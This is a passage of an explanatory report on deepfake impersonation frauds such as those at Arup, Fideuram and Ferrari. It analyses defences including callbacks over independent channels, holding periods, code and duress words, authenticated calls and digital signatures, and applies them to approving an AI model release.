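The impostors claimed to be a chief financial officer, the head of a parent company or the victim's own chief executive, all people the victim had reason to obey. Rank helps a fraudster even when the victim has doubts, because checking an order can look like distrust of the person who gave it. It works on senior people too, as it did on Fideuram's chairman. A fraudster needs a victim who has the power to approve, and Brinsa notes that the New York group typically sought accounting staff with enough authority to send a large wire.

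Secrecy keeps the victim from consulting colleagues who have not heard the story. It is hard to recognise as a warning sign because companies negotiating a real takeover also restrict who may know, for legal reasons. Heaton advises companies to state in writing that no deal, however sensitive, skips the normal payment approval, since a genuine director can tell the second approver about it. This works best if the company names approvers in advance who may always know about confidential deals. Otherwise, an employee might have to choose during a real takeover between breaking the rule and disclosing inside information.

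Urgency played a smaller part than accounts of such frauds often suggest. The Arup fraud lasted about a week and the one at Fideuram three days, although Forbes Italia writes of money vanishing within hours. The victims made fifteen transfers at Arup and eleven at Fideuram, and could have paused before each one. They had time to make a telephone call but no reason to, because the request seemed already confirmed, and secrecy discouraged them from seeking more confirmation. In Ashraf's terms, the fraudsters seem to have compressed the channels for checking more than the time available.

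A cooling-off period alone would therefore have helped less than it seems. A victim who waits overnight without speaking to anyone new will probably still believe the story in the morning. The delay has to be long enough for a particular check, and somebody has to carry out that check.

### False corroboration

False corroboration is confirmation that seems independent but comes from the same attacker. At Arup, it was the other faces on the call. The New York group allegedly used a lawyer who already knew about the deal. At Fideuram, it was a lawyer, a document and a message to a second member of staff.

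A short calculation shows why it is so effective. Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine before any confirmation arrives, and let *c* be the probability that the same confirmation would arrive if the request were forged. Suppose that it always arrives when the request is genuine. After it arrives, the probability that the request is genuine is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

A treasury head might start out 50% sure that a request is genuine, then recall a separate message telling the same story. If only a coincidence could produce a matching message in a fraud, *c*, the chance of seeing one in a fraud, might be 5%, and the probability that the request is genuine rises to 95%. But a fraudster who has planned the operation sends both messages. If *c* is really 90%, the probability rises only to 53%. The strength of the same message as evidence depends on how easily the attacker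 could have sent it.

The same reasoning applies to a crowded video call. Recognising four familiar voices is only slightly better evidence than recognising one, because an attacker who can clone one voice can clone four with little extra work. Earlier figures suggested that recognising a voice makes the real speaker only about 1.2 times as likely as a clone, which raises a 50% probability that the call is genuine to about 54%. Four voices would raise it to about two-thirds if each counted separately, but because they don't, it stays near 54%.

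A second approver can fail for this reason too. Requiring two people to agree protects a payment if the attacker has to deceive each of them separately and might fail with one. At Fideuram, the chairman and the treasury head were both real, and both had heard the same false story. Each could reasonably take the other's belief as support for their own, although neither had checked anything outside the story. Heaton recommends that when two people approve a first payment to a new account, one of them be someone who did not take the original request. Fideuram's treasury head might have met that test, so the approver also needs to check the request using contact details and facts that the requester did not supply.

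An attacker could do the same to the engineer who receives the call at 22:00. Suppose that ten minutes later an email arrives from the company's lawyer with minutes of the committee's meeting attached, and a colleague on the release team says they have also heard about the approval. If one attacker sent the email and also messaged the colleague, the call, the document and the colleague's word are together worth little more as evidence than the call alone. The engineer should ask how the colleague heard before treating their word as confirmation.

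### Which conditions failed, and what stopped the losses

The table compares the two links in each case, on the assumption that the New York allegations are true. The last column is a judgement about what might have worked.

| Case | Condition that failed | What seemed to confirm the request | What stopped or exposed it | What could have stopped it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Identity of the chief financial officer and colleagues | Familiar faces on the call | The employee contacted headquarters, after 15 transfers | The same enquiry before the first transfer |
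| Fideuram | Identity of the chief executive and lawyer; the evidence of authorisation was also forged | A cloned voice, a power of attorney and a matching message to the treasury head | A Portuguese bank raised the alarm | A call to Messina on a known number, or a ban on starting transfers by message |
| New York investment bank | Identity of the chief executive and lawyer | The lawyer, and the non-disclosure agreement | The back office stopped the wire | Ringing the law firm's switchboard |
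| Rhode Island bank | Identity of the chief executive and lawyer | The same alleged routine | Nothing stopped the wire | A hold on the payment until someone outside the deal had checked it |

In every case, the fraudsters faked the identity behind the instruction to the victim, and the victim then gave a real order. They had apparently not prepared headquarters, the Portuguese bank or the back office. This is partly to be expected, because people who believed the story were unlikely to expose it. Still, it is a practical reason to route a large decision through someone whom an attacker would not think to contact or could not identify. The usual way to do this deliberately is to call back on a number already on file.

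Payments have a safeguard that many other decisions lack, because the money has to arrive at a bank with its own staff, rules and legal duties. If an engineer publishes a model's weights on a forged approval, no such institution receives them, and no missing sum appears in the accounts afterwards. The developer would have to build an equivalent of the back office into the release process.

### How much money deepfake fraud takes

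Published totals for deepfake fraud, including those for the cases above, deserve caution because reports can count losses differently. Forbes Italia's headline puts the Fideuram fraud at €95 million, which is the money sent, while Avico's puts it at €36 million, which is the money still missing. Both figures are defensible, but a total that mixes the two methods means little.

The New York total is harder to examine. The Justice Department's press release gives it as $129 million in the title and "more than $100 million" in the opening. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds up the six losses itemised in the release, from $2.7 million at the Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, and reaches about $31.9 million. That leaves about three-quarters of the alleged total without a breakdown. Prosecutors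 may well have evidence for the rest, but outsiders cannot yet check how many victims it covers or what part AI played in each loss.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that one defendant boasted of laundering $400 million since 1994. In Bot Mutiny's account of the same release, he claimed to have laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the past three years. In both versions the amount is a boast, and it doesn't measure what victims lost to deepfakes.

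Banks' own figures are a better guide to scale, though they do not count deepfakes separately. Heaton cites the half-year report of UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. Losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. Within that total:

- "CEO fraud", in which the fraudster poses as a senior executive, more than doubled to £3.3 million. It had the highest average loss per case of any type of scam.
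- Invoice and mandate fraud, in which the fraudster convinces the victim that a supplier's bank details have changed, cost £18.7 million, three-quarters of it from business accounts.

CEO fraud made up about 1% of the money that British victims were tricked into sending, and false bank details accounted for more than five times as much. An institution that prepares only for AI impersonation of its chief executive remains exposed to the larger loss, but checking a payee's details with a known contact helps against both.

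The £3.3 million figure could overstate or understate losses to deepfake fraud. Some of it may not involve AI, because CEO fraud can be committed by email without synthetic voice or video. But the British company in the New York case allegedly lost $11.6 million, well over twice the national figure for the half-year. That loss may fall in another period or outside what UK Finance collects. A single large fraud can change a total this small several-fold, so one doubling is weak evidence of a trend.

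Many widely circulated totals come from companies that sell detection tools or advice, and Heaton's own firm offers to write payment rules for its clients. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but the commercial interest makes it important to know whether each one is a count of reported losses, an estimate of unreported ones, or a projection of future growth, and whether it includes cases in which AI played only a small part. At Fideuram, for instance, the fraud began with a text message that anybody could have written without AI, and nobody knows how much of the €95.2 million would have left the bank without the cloned voice.

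### Attempts that never become cases

The public record consists mostly of large, successful frauds that came to the attention of police or the press. Failed attempts usually go unreported outside the company, and the exceptions tend to involve well-known names. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025), for example, mentions a foiled call impersonating Ferrari's chief executive, alongside calls impersonating Italy's defence minister. Successful frauds can stay hidden too, because a company that has lost money may prefer to keep quiet.

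The New York indictment gives a rough idea of how many failed attempts are missing from the accounts. The six itemised losses average about $5.3 million. If they are typical, a total of $129 million implies about 24 successful frauds. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, so the success rate would be about 1% with 2,000 targets and lower with more. Both assumptions are weak, because prosecutors may have itemised unusually large losses and "targeted" may include companies where nobody opened the email. But most approaches probably failed, and the accounts of the case describe only one failure, the attempt on the investment bank.

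This limits what anyone can learn from the features that successful frauds share. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and all 20 invoked secrecy. If all 1,000 attempts invoked it, the pattern is no evidence of whether secrecy helped. If only 500 did, 4% of those succeeded and none of the others did, which would be strong evidence that secrecy helped. Someone who sees only the 20 successes can't tell which of these happened.

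The same gap affects the evidence on how well controls work. A fraud that succeeds despite a two-approver rule becomes public and makes the rule look weak, but when the rule stops a fraud, the company may record a cancelled payment and tell nobody. Measuring how well two approvers, a back office or a delay protects a payment would require records of failed attempts, including what the impostor tried, who became suspicious and which check ended the attempt. The New York indictment describes only one failed attempt and does not include the reason the back office intervened.

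## Confirming a request over an independent channel

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request over a channel other than the one it arrived on. For example, an engineer who gets a video call from someone who appears to be the chair can hang up and ring the chair's mobile. The engineer doesn't have to judge whether the face on the screen was real, because an impostor could answer the second call only by having taken control of the chair's number in advance.

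NIST's current digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63-4) define a stricter, automated version of this check for people logging in to online services. In the volume on authenticators, Temoshok and colleagues describe an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the person logging in must possess and control, and that communicates securely with the service over a separate channel. The service sends a random secret of at least six digits over one channel, and the person transfers it to the other, for instance by typing a code from their phone into a web page. The secret works only once, and the login fails if it isn't completed within ten minutes.

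Having the person transfer the secret from one channel to the other ties both channels to the same event. Some systems instead displayed a secret on each channel and asked the person to compare them and press "approve". The current guidelines reject this method because people may approve without comparing, sometimes just to stop a flood of requests that an attacker has triggered. A chair who receives a text reading "Did you approve tonight's release? Reply YES" could also agree without checking. A telephone check should therefore require the chair to state the details of the decision rather than just agree to them.

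### What makes a channel independent

A second channel is independent if the attacker did not supply it, does not control it and has not prepared the person at the other end. The relying party can take four precautions:

- Use contact details held beforehand. A number that arrives with the request, or shortly before it, may be the attacker's.
- Use a different account and device. If the attacker has taken over the chair's work account, a message to that account reaches the attacker.
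- Place the call. Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, but this doesn't redirect a call that the recipient dials.
- Reach a second person whom the attacker has not contacted. The chair may believe a false story, and somebody who hasn't heard it may notice what is wrong.

NIST's rules are looser about devices, allowing both channels to end on the same phone as long as the phone doesn't pass information between them without its owner's participation. The latest revision also lifted a ban on internet telephone numbers, according to NIST's *Change Log*. Both allowances may be reasonable for an ordinary login, but an office number often rings in the same software the company uses for video calls. An attacker who controls the chair's account there could place the false call and then answer the callback.

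Even a number that the relying party looks up may come from the attacker. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena, 2026) studied this problem in messaging apps, where a central server tells users which cryptographic key belongs to each contact. Some researchers have proposed that the app show a contact's social media profiles to make the key easier to check. Alatawi and colleagues simulated a dishonest server that supplied a false key along with fake profiles. Thirty technically skilled people accepted the fakes in 93% of trials, compared with 96% for genuine profiles and 2% for clearly mismatched ones.

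A user's acceptance of a profile was therefore almost no evidence that it was genuine, since the ratio of 96 to 93 is about 1.03. The paper also proves that if the server can copy everything the user sees, and the user knows nothing about the contact from elsewhere, real and fake profiles give the user identical information. A staff directory has the same weakness if an attacker can edit it. The relying party needs a copy of the contact details that the attacker could not have changed.

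### A callback, step by step

Suppose the developer requires a callback before every release, and the engineer has received the video call and a written resolution. The times below are illustrative.

1. The engineer ends the call without agreeing to anything, and notes the time, the caller's account and the exact request. The engineer declines any offer to transfer the call.
2. The engineer opens a contact list that committee members filled in when they joined. The company keeps it outside the system that carried the video call, and it shows when each entry last changed. The engineer avoids any entry less than two weeks old.
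3. Using a different device, the engineer rings the chair's listed number.
4. The engineer asks, "What has the committee decided today?" The chair has to supply the model's version, who may use it, the date and any conditions.
5. The engineer reads the resolution back word for word while the chair follows in the committee's own copy.
6. The engineer rings the committee's secretary and asks who attended and how they voted, before mentioning anything the chair said.
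7. The engineer logs the numbers dialled and where they came from, the times, who answered, what each person said without prompting, and any discrepancy.
8. The release stays on hold until both confirmations are in the log, and in any case until 09:00.

The caller asks the chair an open question before reading the decision text aloud, because "Did you approve the release?" invites a yes, and the real chair may be thinking of another decision. Reading the text aloud would then reveal whether someone had substituted a different one. The secretary's answers help show whether the decision followed the required procedure.

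If nobody answers, the hold continues. A text from the chair's number saying "in a meeting, go ahead" doesn't count as confirmation, because it is another message the engineer would have to verify. If the chair answers and knows nothing about a release, the engineer should warn the other staff who can launch one, since the impostor may try them next. The company should also keep that night's log. Records of failed attempts would show which checks stop impostors, which is hard to learn from successful frauds alone.

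An engineer who receives an order to halt a dangerous model should halt it first and then make the same calls to confirm the order.

### Holding periods

A holding period delays action on a request. Delay alone would not have exposed the frauds at Arup and Fideuram, so a holding period has to last until somebody completes a check, or allow objections from people the attacker has not deceived.

The company can create that chance by automatically notifying all five committee members whenever anyone requests a release. If each member has a 50% chance of reading the notice before morning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. This assumes that the members read their messages independently and that the attacker can't suppress the notice. A member who sees a false claim about the committee must also object, which is more likely if the notice names a person to call.

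Changes to contact details also need a delay before they take effect. Otherwise, an attacker can change the chair's number on Monday and pass the callback on Tuesday. NIST's guidelines treat changing a registered telephone number as seriously as adding a new authentication device. Changes to bank details pose a similar risk. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 corporate staff about payment fraud. One described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and somebody entered the new details into the system before the treasury department could confirm them. If the system had held those details as pending, the treasury department would have had time to ring the supplier.

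How long to wait before acting depends on how hard the action is to reverse. One night may be enough before deploying a model that the developer can switch off again, while publishing a model's weights could justify several days and more than one confirmation.

### How much independence is worth

Suppose a fake passes the video call 60% of the time and an independent callback 2% of the time. It then passes both 1.2% of the time (0.60 × 0.02). This calculation is correct only if the 2% is the rate for callbacks made by people the video has already convinced, because they may listen less carefully than someone with no opinion.

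Now suppose that in 20% of attacks, the attacker has also captured the second channel or primed the person who answers, so that the callback always passes. The probability becomes

0.60 × (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 13%.

That is almost eleven times the earlier figure. In general, let *v* be the chance that a fake passes the video call, *b* the chance that it passes an independent callback, and *s* the share of attacks in which the second channel is not independent. The fake passes both checks with probability *v*((1 − *s*)*b* + *s*).

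| Fake passes the video call (*v*) | Fake passes an independent callback (*b*) | Second channel captured or primed (*s*) | Fake passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 2% | 20% | 13.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate which improvements matter most. If the attacker has captured the channel in 20% of attacks, perfecting callbacks over independent channels barely lowers the attacker's overall success rate. Reducing that share to 5% lowers the success rate by about two-thirds. Even a flawless deepfake then succeeds less often than a mediocre one does when the share is 20%.

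Assuming that a captured channel always passes may be slightly pessimistic. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017), a study of people comparing security codes remotely, notes that an attacker with full control of the second channel may succeed every time unless the user mistakenly rejects a matching code, which users did up to about 20% of the time. If a fifth of captured callbacks failed this way, the 13% would fall to about 10.6%, but genuine callers would also be mistakenly rejected.

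### How second channels fail

The simplest way for a callback to fail is for staff to ring a number that the fraudster supplied. One respondent to AFP's survey described a fraudster who posed as a client and emailed new bank details. Accounts staff rang the number in the email, and whoever answered confirmed the details. The company avoided a loss only by luck. The system failed to update the account correctly, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires.

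Calling a number on file is unreliable if the attacker has taken over the number. In a SIM swap, the attacker persuades a telephone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, and then receives the victim's calls. NIST's guidelines restrict the use of the telephone network for out-of-band authentication and advise services to check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or a transfer of the number to another company, before sending a code. An engineer usually can't see these signs, which is a reason to list a second number for each member, with a different provider.

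Written confirmation is weak because attackers can hijack the accounts used to send it. In AFP's survey, 36% of organisations reported fraudulent texts from known numbers on compromised phones. That figure is probably a share of a smaller group, because only 28% received any scam texts on company phones. If it is a share of that 28%, about one in ten organisations that experienced payment fraud received such texts. NIST's guidelines prohibit using email for out-of-band authentication because an attacker may need only a password to read it and can intercept or reroute it in transit.

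Two deceived people can also confirm each other's mistake, as Fideuram's chairman and treasury head may have done. Hospitals have studied a similar weakness in the rule that two nurses must check a dose before giving a drug. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% of those checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce errors, even though nobody was trying to mislead the nurses. A fraudster primes people on purpose, so the engineer asks the secretary about the meeting before repeating the chair's account.

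### The Ferrari question

Sometimes a relying party can expose an impostor without leaving the call. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages claiming to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reconstructed the episode from the messages and people familiar with it. The messages came from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition, asked the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and urged "utmost discretion".

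The impostor then telephoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge. The executive grew suspicious and began to notice that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. When the executive said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

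MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing a potentially major loss. But the executive was already suspicious and might have refused anyway. The question let him settle the matter quickly without accusing his boss of anything.

Asking which book Vigna had recommended was a good test because it concerned a recent conversation that an outsider was unlikely to know about. If he had recommended the book by email, someone with access to his mailbox could have found the title. Questions about a person's history are worse, since the answers are often public or stolen. In its guidelines, NIST tells services not to prompt people for security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose passwords. A question about a conversation also works only if the two people have had a suitable one and the real chief executive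 remembers it. A wrong answer should lead to a callback, because a real executive who has forgotten the book looks like an impostor.

### Code words and duress words

A code word replaces the improvised question with a secret that people agree on beforehand, but it leaks easily. Saying it reveals it to everyone on the call and to any software that records or transcribes the meeting. People who fear forgetting it may save it in an email or chat, where an intruder would search. An impostor can also get it by calling the chair, posing as the engineer and asking.

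Sharing the word widely makes this worse. If 12 people know it and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The leak may go unnoticed, and an impostor who learns the word will then be more convincing than if no word were used.

Single-use codes prevent an impostor from reusing a code recorded on an earlier call. NIST's guidelines describe printed lists of secrets, each at least six digits long, which a service can deliver in person or by post and accept only once. The engineer could ask for code 17, check it and cross it off. An impostor could still keep the engineer waiting while an accomplice talks the real chair into revealing code 17, so the guidelines don't count such codes as resistant to phishing. If the engineer places the call and then asks for the code, the impostor must also have taken control of the chair's telephone.

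Neither a callback nor a code can reveal that the chair is being coerced. A duress word is a harmless-sounding phrase that lets the chair warn the engineer without alerting the person making the threat. It has to fit naturally into the conversation, and the engineer has to reply as if nothing were wrong. A standing hold makes that reply easier, because the engineer can give the same answer as on every other night, "it will go out at nine, after the usual checks."

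A coercer who knows about the scheme may demand that the chair leave out the duress phrase. A safer scheme includes one of two ordinary phrases in every callback, one meaning that all is well and the other meaning duress. A listener who doesn't know the phrases can't tell which is which. People also need to rehearse the scheme, since they may forget the duress phrase when frightened or say it absent-mindedly.

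### Reading a code aloud on an encrypted call

People on encrypted calls use another kind of spoken code to check for a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly connects to both callers. Juola (1996), in *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, gives the example of Mike, who works at Alice's hotel. Mike reroutes Alice's call to himself and calls Bob. Both connections are encrypted, but Mike is at one end of each, so he can hear everything.

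A short authentication string is meant to reveal whether Mike is intercepting the call. Alice's and Bob's telephones exchange data to create an encryption key, and each computes a short string from the exchange. If the telephones are connected directly, the strings match. If Mike is in the middle, he has a separate exchange with each telephone, so Alice might see 24641 while Bob sees 39715. They read their strings aloud and hang up if they differ. With a string of 20 binary digits, Mike has about one chance in a million (2⁻²⁰) of producing a match by luck.

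The check assumes that Mike can't speak in Bob's voice. Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested this assumption with attacks in which Mike blocks Bob's spoken code, "39715", and plays Alice "24641" in Bob's voice. They made the false codes either by rearranging digits and words from recordings of the victim or by converting another person's voice with software trained on less than three minutes of the victim's speech.

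Thirty people listened to three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether later clips came from the same person. They accepted 78% of the rearranged codes, 55% of the genuine codes, 51% of the converted codes, and 18% of the codes in a different person's voice. The genuine clips had different background noise, which may explain why listeners accepted them less often than the rearranged ones. Most participants were not native English speakers, and the voices were new to them. In a separate video test, only two participants noticed that the speaker's lips didn't match the substituted code.

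*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011), the specification of a widely known protocol for such calls, argued that voice imitation was not a practical threat because an attacker could not know when the callers would read the code, who would read it or how they would work it into the conversation. It also said that callers didn't need to know each other's voices, because they would notice if the voice reading the code differed from the voice in the rest of the call. Live voice conversion weakens both arguments, because the attacker can react to the conversation as it happens and use the same false voice throughout.

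A later study by Shirvanian and Saxena, *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (2015), found that people made errors both in comparing the codes and in recognising the speaker. A group at Texas A&M describes software that transcribes the spoken code and compares it automatically. This removes mistakes in the comparison, but the user must still recognise the voice, which is the step that attackers target with voice clones.

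*VOICE-ZEUS* (2023) points out that a Zoom host can verify the meeting's security code only by reading it aloud in the meeting, so the check uses the channel it is supposed to test. The paper simulates an attacker who rearranges recorded digits to produce a new code in the victim's voice. Zoom's *Areas to Improve* acknowledges that deepfakes can defeat the company's defences against man-in-the-middle attacks. It adds that a participant with help from a malicious server could inject false audio and video of another participant without anyone else knowing.

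A more basic problem for the engineer is that the codes also match when the caller is the impostor, because the two telephones really are connected to each other. A match shows that nobody is between the engineer and the caller, but it doesn't establish who the caller is.

If people compare the code once in person, they don't have to rely on recognising a voice. Zimmermann's protocol then stores a shared secret on both telephones, uses it to authenticate the next call and replaces it each time. Committee members could do this with the engineer when they take office. If a telephone later warns that the stored secrets don't match, the member might only have a new telephone, but reading the code aloud would no longer be enough to confirm that. The member and the engineer would have to meet again or use another independent channel.

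### CallShield

Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, put the proof of identity into the sound of an ordinary telephone call, without relying on what the voice sounds like. The two people first share a secret key offline. During the call, their devices hide data in the speech as changes too slight to notice, at one bit every 40 milliseconds, or 25 bits a second. The exchange has four stages:

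1. The caller's device sends a short signal to start.
2. The recipient's device replies with a fresh challenge of 128 bits, half of it a random number for that session.
3. The caller's device combines the challenge with the secret key to compute a 128-bit code, and sends the code back.
4. The recipient's device makes the same computation. If the results match, it sends a signal to finish.

A perfect voice clone fails this test because it doesn't have the key. A recording of an earlier call fails too, because the challenge is new each time. Telephone lines garble some of the bits, so CallShield adds enough redundancy to correct up to 55 errors, which lengthens the challenge and the code to 511 bits each. At 25 bits a second, each takes about 20 seconds to send.

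On clean audio, 86% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 99.2% when the devices could resend failed parts. With a fifth of the signal distorted, the success rate was about 95% or better after retries. The process took 63 seconds on average, and the callers could keep talking while it ran. Many first attempts failed during silences and long, low vowels, which give the software less sound to hide a bit in.

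These results come from recorded conversations sent through a simulated telephone channel, so performance on real networks may differ. The researchers also assume that the attacker can't take over a call in progress. The code covers only the challenge and not the words that people speak, so someone who cut into the call after authentication could say anything.

CallShield shows that a device with the right key is on the line, so a thief with the chair's unlocked telephone might pass. The engineer and the chair must also have set up the key through a channel they trusted at the time. Because both hold the same key, either could have computed the code, so a recording can't prove to an auditor that the chair was the caller. A digital signature avoids this last problem because only the signer holds the secret key.

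### Whether staff follow the rule

No published field study seems to measure how often staff make a required callback while a senior person is pressing them not to. AFP's two stories show that staff can call the wrong number or act before confirmation arrives, but not how often they do.

The hospital research suggests that a check can be recorded as done and still be weak. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses often treated the second check as a formality because they were short of staff and time and were familiar with the drugs and patients. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone who has made 50 callbacks without finding a fraud could easily come to think the same way. Hospital work is repetitive, though, and staff may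 find it easier to stay attentive when their committee approves only ten releases a year.

An institution can estimate how often its own staff fail by running drills in which a colleague plays the impostor. If nobody fails in *n* independent drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty drills without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 10%, and supporting the 2% in the earlier example would take about 150. Few companies will run that many, so most should treat a low assumed rate as a guess. The impostor should claim high rank and object to the callback, since a polite, unhurried caller wouldn't test whether staff insist on it under pressure.

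### Speed and rank

The calls themselves take perhaps ten minutes, which is little compared with the time needed to prepare a release or a takeover, although the usual objection to callbacks is that they are slow. The overnight hold causes a longer delay, but the institution can limit it to the few actions that would do serious damage and are hard to reverse. It can also plan a genuine urgent release in advance, with confirmers on call.

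Letting more people confirm a decision reduces delays but gives an attacker more targets. If the chair is unreachable on one evening in ten, a rule that only the chair can confirm will delay one genuine decision in ten. If any of three members can confirm, each is unreachable as often as the chair, and their absences are unrelated, all three are unreachable only 0.1% of the time. But if an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each member's telephone, the chance of capturing at least one of the three is about 14%. An engineer who messages all three and accepts the first reply may well hear from the attacker, who has every reason to answer quickly. The engineer should instead choose at random whom to ring first.

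The other objection is that a callback insults senior people. The Ferrari executive apologised before asking his question, and a junior employee might not have dared to ask it. Requiring a callback for every release removes most of the insult, because the callback no longer implies that the engineer doubts this particular caller. The rule has to apply to the chair too, since someone impersonating the chair can use any exemption the chair has.

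The chair can also end each approval call by telling the engineer to ring back. Once real members do this routinely, the engineer has another reason to ring back if a caller takes offence at the idea.

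## Digital signatures by one officer or several

A callback relies on the engineer to judge whether a voice is genuine. If the committee sends a digitally signed resolution instead, the engineer can verify the signature mathematically at any hour, without contacting anyone. The mathematics is rarely the weak point. Attackers have more success exploiting the procedures around it, such as how a member replaces a lost key or what the screen shows when they sign.

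### Making and checking a signature

The chair has two keys, which are large numbers that a computer generates as a pair. The private key stays secret, and the public key can go to anyone. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure, which in most of the approved schemes runs as follows:

1. The chair's device puts the resolution through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value called a digest. Changing one word produces a completely different digest.
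2. The device computes the signature from the digest and the private key.
3. The chair sends the engineer the resolution and the signature.
4. The engineer's software computes the digest again from the text that arrived, and uses the chair's public key to test whether the signature fits.

The signature check fails if somebody changes "200 outside testers" to "the general public" in transit. It can also fail because a mail program altered a line break, and the failure doesn't show the cause.

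A perfect clone of the chair's voice does not help anyone forge the chair's digital signature, because producing the signature requires the chair's private key. An impostor can still use a cloned voice to persuade the chair to sign something, or a help desk to issue a new key in the chair's name.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key on a particular text. The engineer needs separate evidence that the key belongs to the chair. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair and use it to sign a text in the US president's name. That signature would pass the mathematical test.

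Of the six conditions for a genuine decision, a digital signature covers integrity, and it covers identity once somebody has tied the key to a person. A date and a model version in the text help with freshness. Authorisation and procedural validity depend on records of who holds which powers and what happened at the meeting. A signature made with the chair's own key does not show that the chair had the power to decide, or that the chair read the resolution, understood it and agreed to it freely.

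Unlike the shared key in CallShield, a signature also gives the engineer evidence of who signed, which an auditor can check later. NIST calls this non-repudiation, because the signer "cannot easily repudiate the signature at a later time". The chair could still claim that a thief used the key, or that the screen showed a different text from the one signed, and either claim might be true.

### A name typed into a signing service

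Boards often sign documents through a web service that emails each director a link. The director opens the document, types a name and presses a button. The service records that someone with access to the link did this at a certain time, but that person could be an intruder who can read the director's mailbox.

Such services commonly add a digital signature to the finished file, and the engineer's software may then report that the document is signed and unaltered. But if the service signed with its own key, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since then. It doesn't show who typed the chair's name. Some services also let directors sign with their own keys. The engineer can open the signature's details to see whose key was used.

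A typed name can still bind the signer in law, but that is a separate matter from how well it identifies them.

### Enrolling a key and keeping it safe

All the evidence that a key belongs to the chair comes from its enrolment, when somebody recorded the public key under the chair's name. Usually, the owner proves their identity to a certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust, and the authority signs a certificate linking the name to the key. The owner must also prove that they hold the matching private key. Otherwise, NIST explains, a dishonest person could register someone else's public key as their own and claim to be the source of messages that person had signed.

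A company with a five-member committee can enrol its members' signing keys itself. Each new member comes to the office with a passport, generates a pair of keys and signs a random number that the secretary has just read out. The secretary and the engineer each keep a copy of the public key. If the member enrolled by video call, an impostor using a face swap might take their place. The impostor could then produce valid signatures until somebody noticed, whereas a fake call that fools the engineer leads to one bad release.

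The member should generate the keys on a hardware token, a small device that stores the private key and computes signatures internally. Malware on the member's laptop can't then copy the key, though it may be able to send the token a different text to sign. If the IT department generated the keys, it could keep copies and sign as anyone on the committee.

The token has to come from a trustworthy source. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, describes thefts from more than 300 devices bought to protect cryptocurrency. The devices appear to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna, which captured the owner's secret and sent it to the thieves over the mobile network. If a committee buys five tokens in one order from one reseller, all five could be compromised in the same way.

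### Linking the key to an office, and ending the link

A certificate normally names a person, but the engineer also needs to know what that person may decide. The company therefore needs a directory that links each key to a name, an office, a list of powers and the dates when those powers start and end. The chair's entry might allow that key to halt a model alone but to approve a release only together with other members. Anyone who can edit the directory can make themselves chair, so changing it should require at least as much approval as the decisions it controls.

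When a director leaves, the company has to revoke their key, marking it as invalid from a stated time. Resolutions signed before then remain valid, so a former chair who kept the token could sign a new text and backdate it. The engineer therefore can't rely on a date the signer wrote. A separate service can add its own signed record of when each resolution arrived, or the release system can accept only resolutions that reach it while the key is still valid.

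The engineer also needs an up-to-date list of revoked keys. If the list is unavailable, a release can wait until it can be checked, but an order to halt a dangerous model should take effect at once.

### Replacing a lost key

When a chair loses a token, someone has to decide whether the person asking for a new one is really the chair. Suppose the company's help desk enrols a new key after a video call, and a fake passes such a call 60% of the time, as in the earlier callback example. However strong the signature scheme is, an attacker doesn't need to forge a signature, because a fake call to the help desk will usually get them a valid key.

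Replacing a key should require more proof than cancelling one. If someone falsely reports the chair's token as lost, the chair can't sign for a few days, but someone who fraudulently obtains a replacement can sign as the chair. The help desk can therefore cancel a key over the phone, but a replacement should require enrolling in person, as the original did. The company should notify all the members whenever anybody requests a replacement. It could also prevent a new key from approving releases for the first week, while letting it halt a model immediately.

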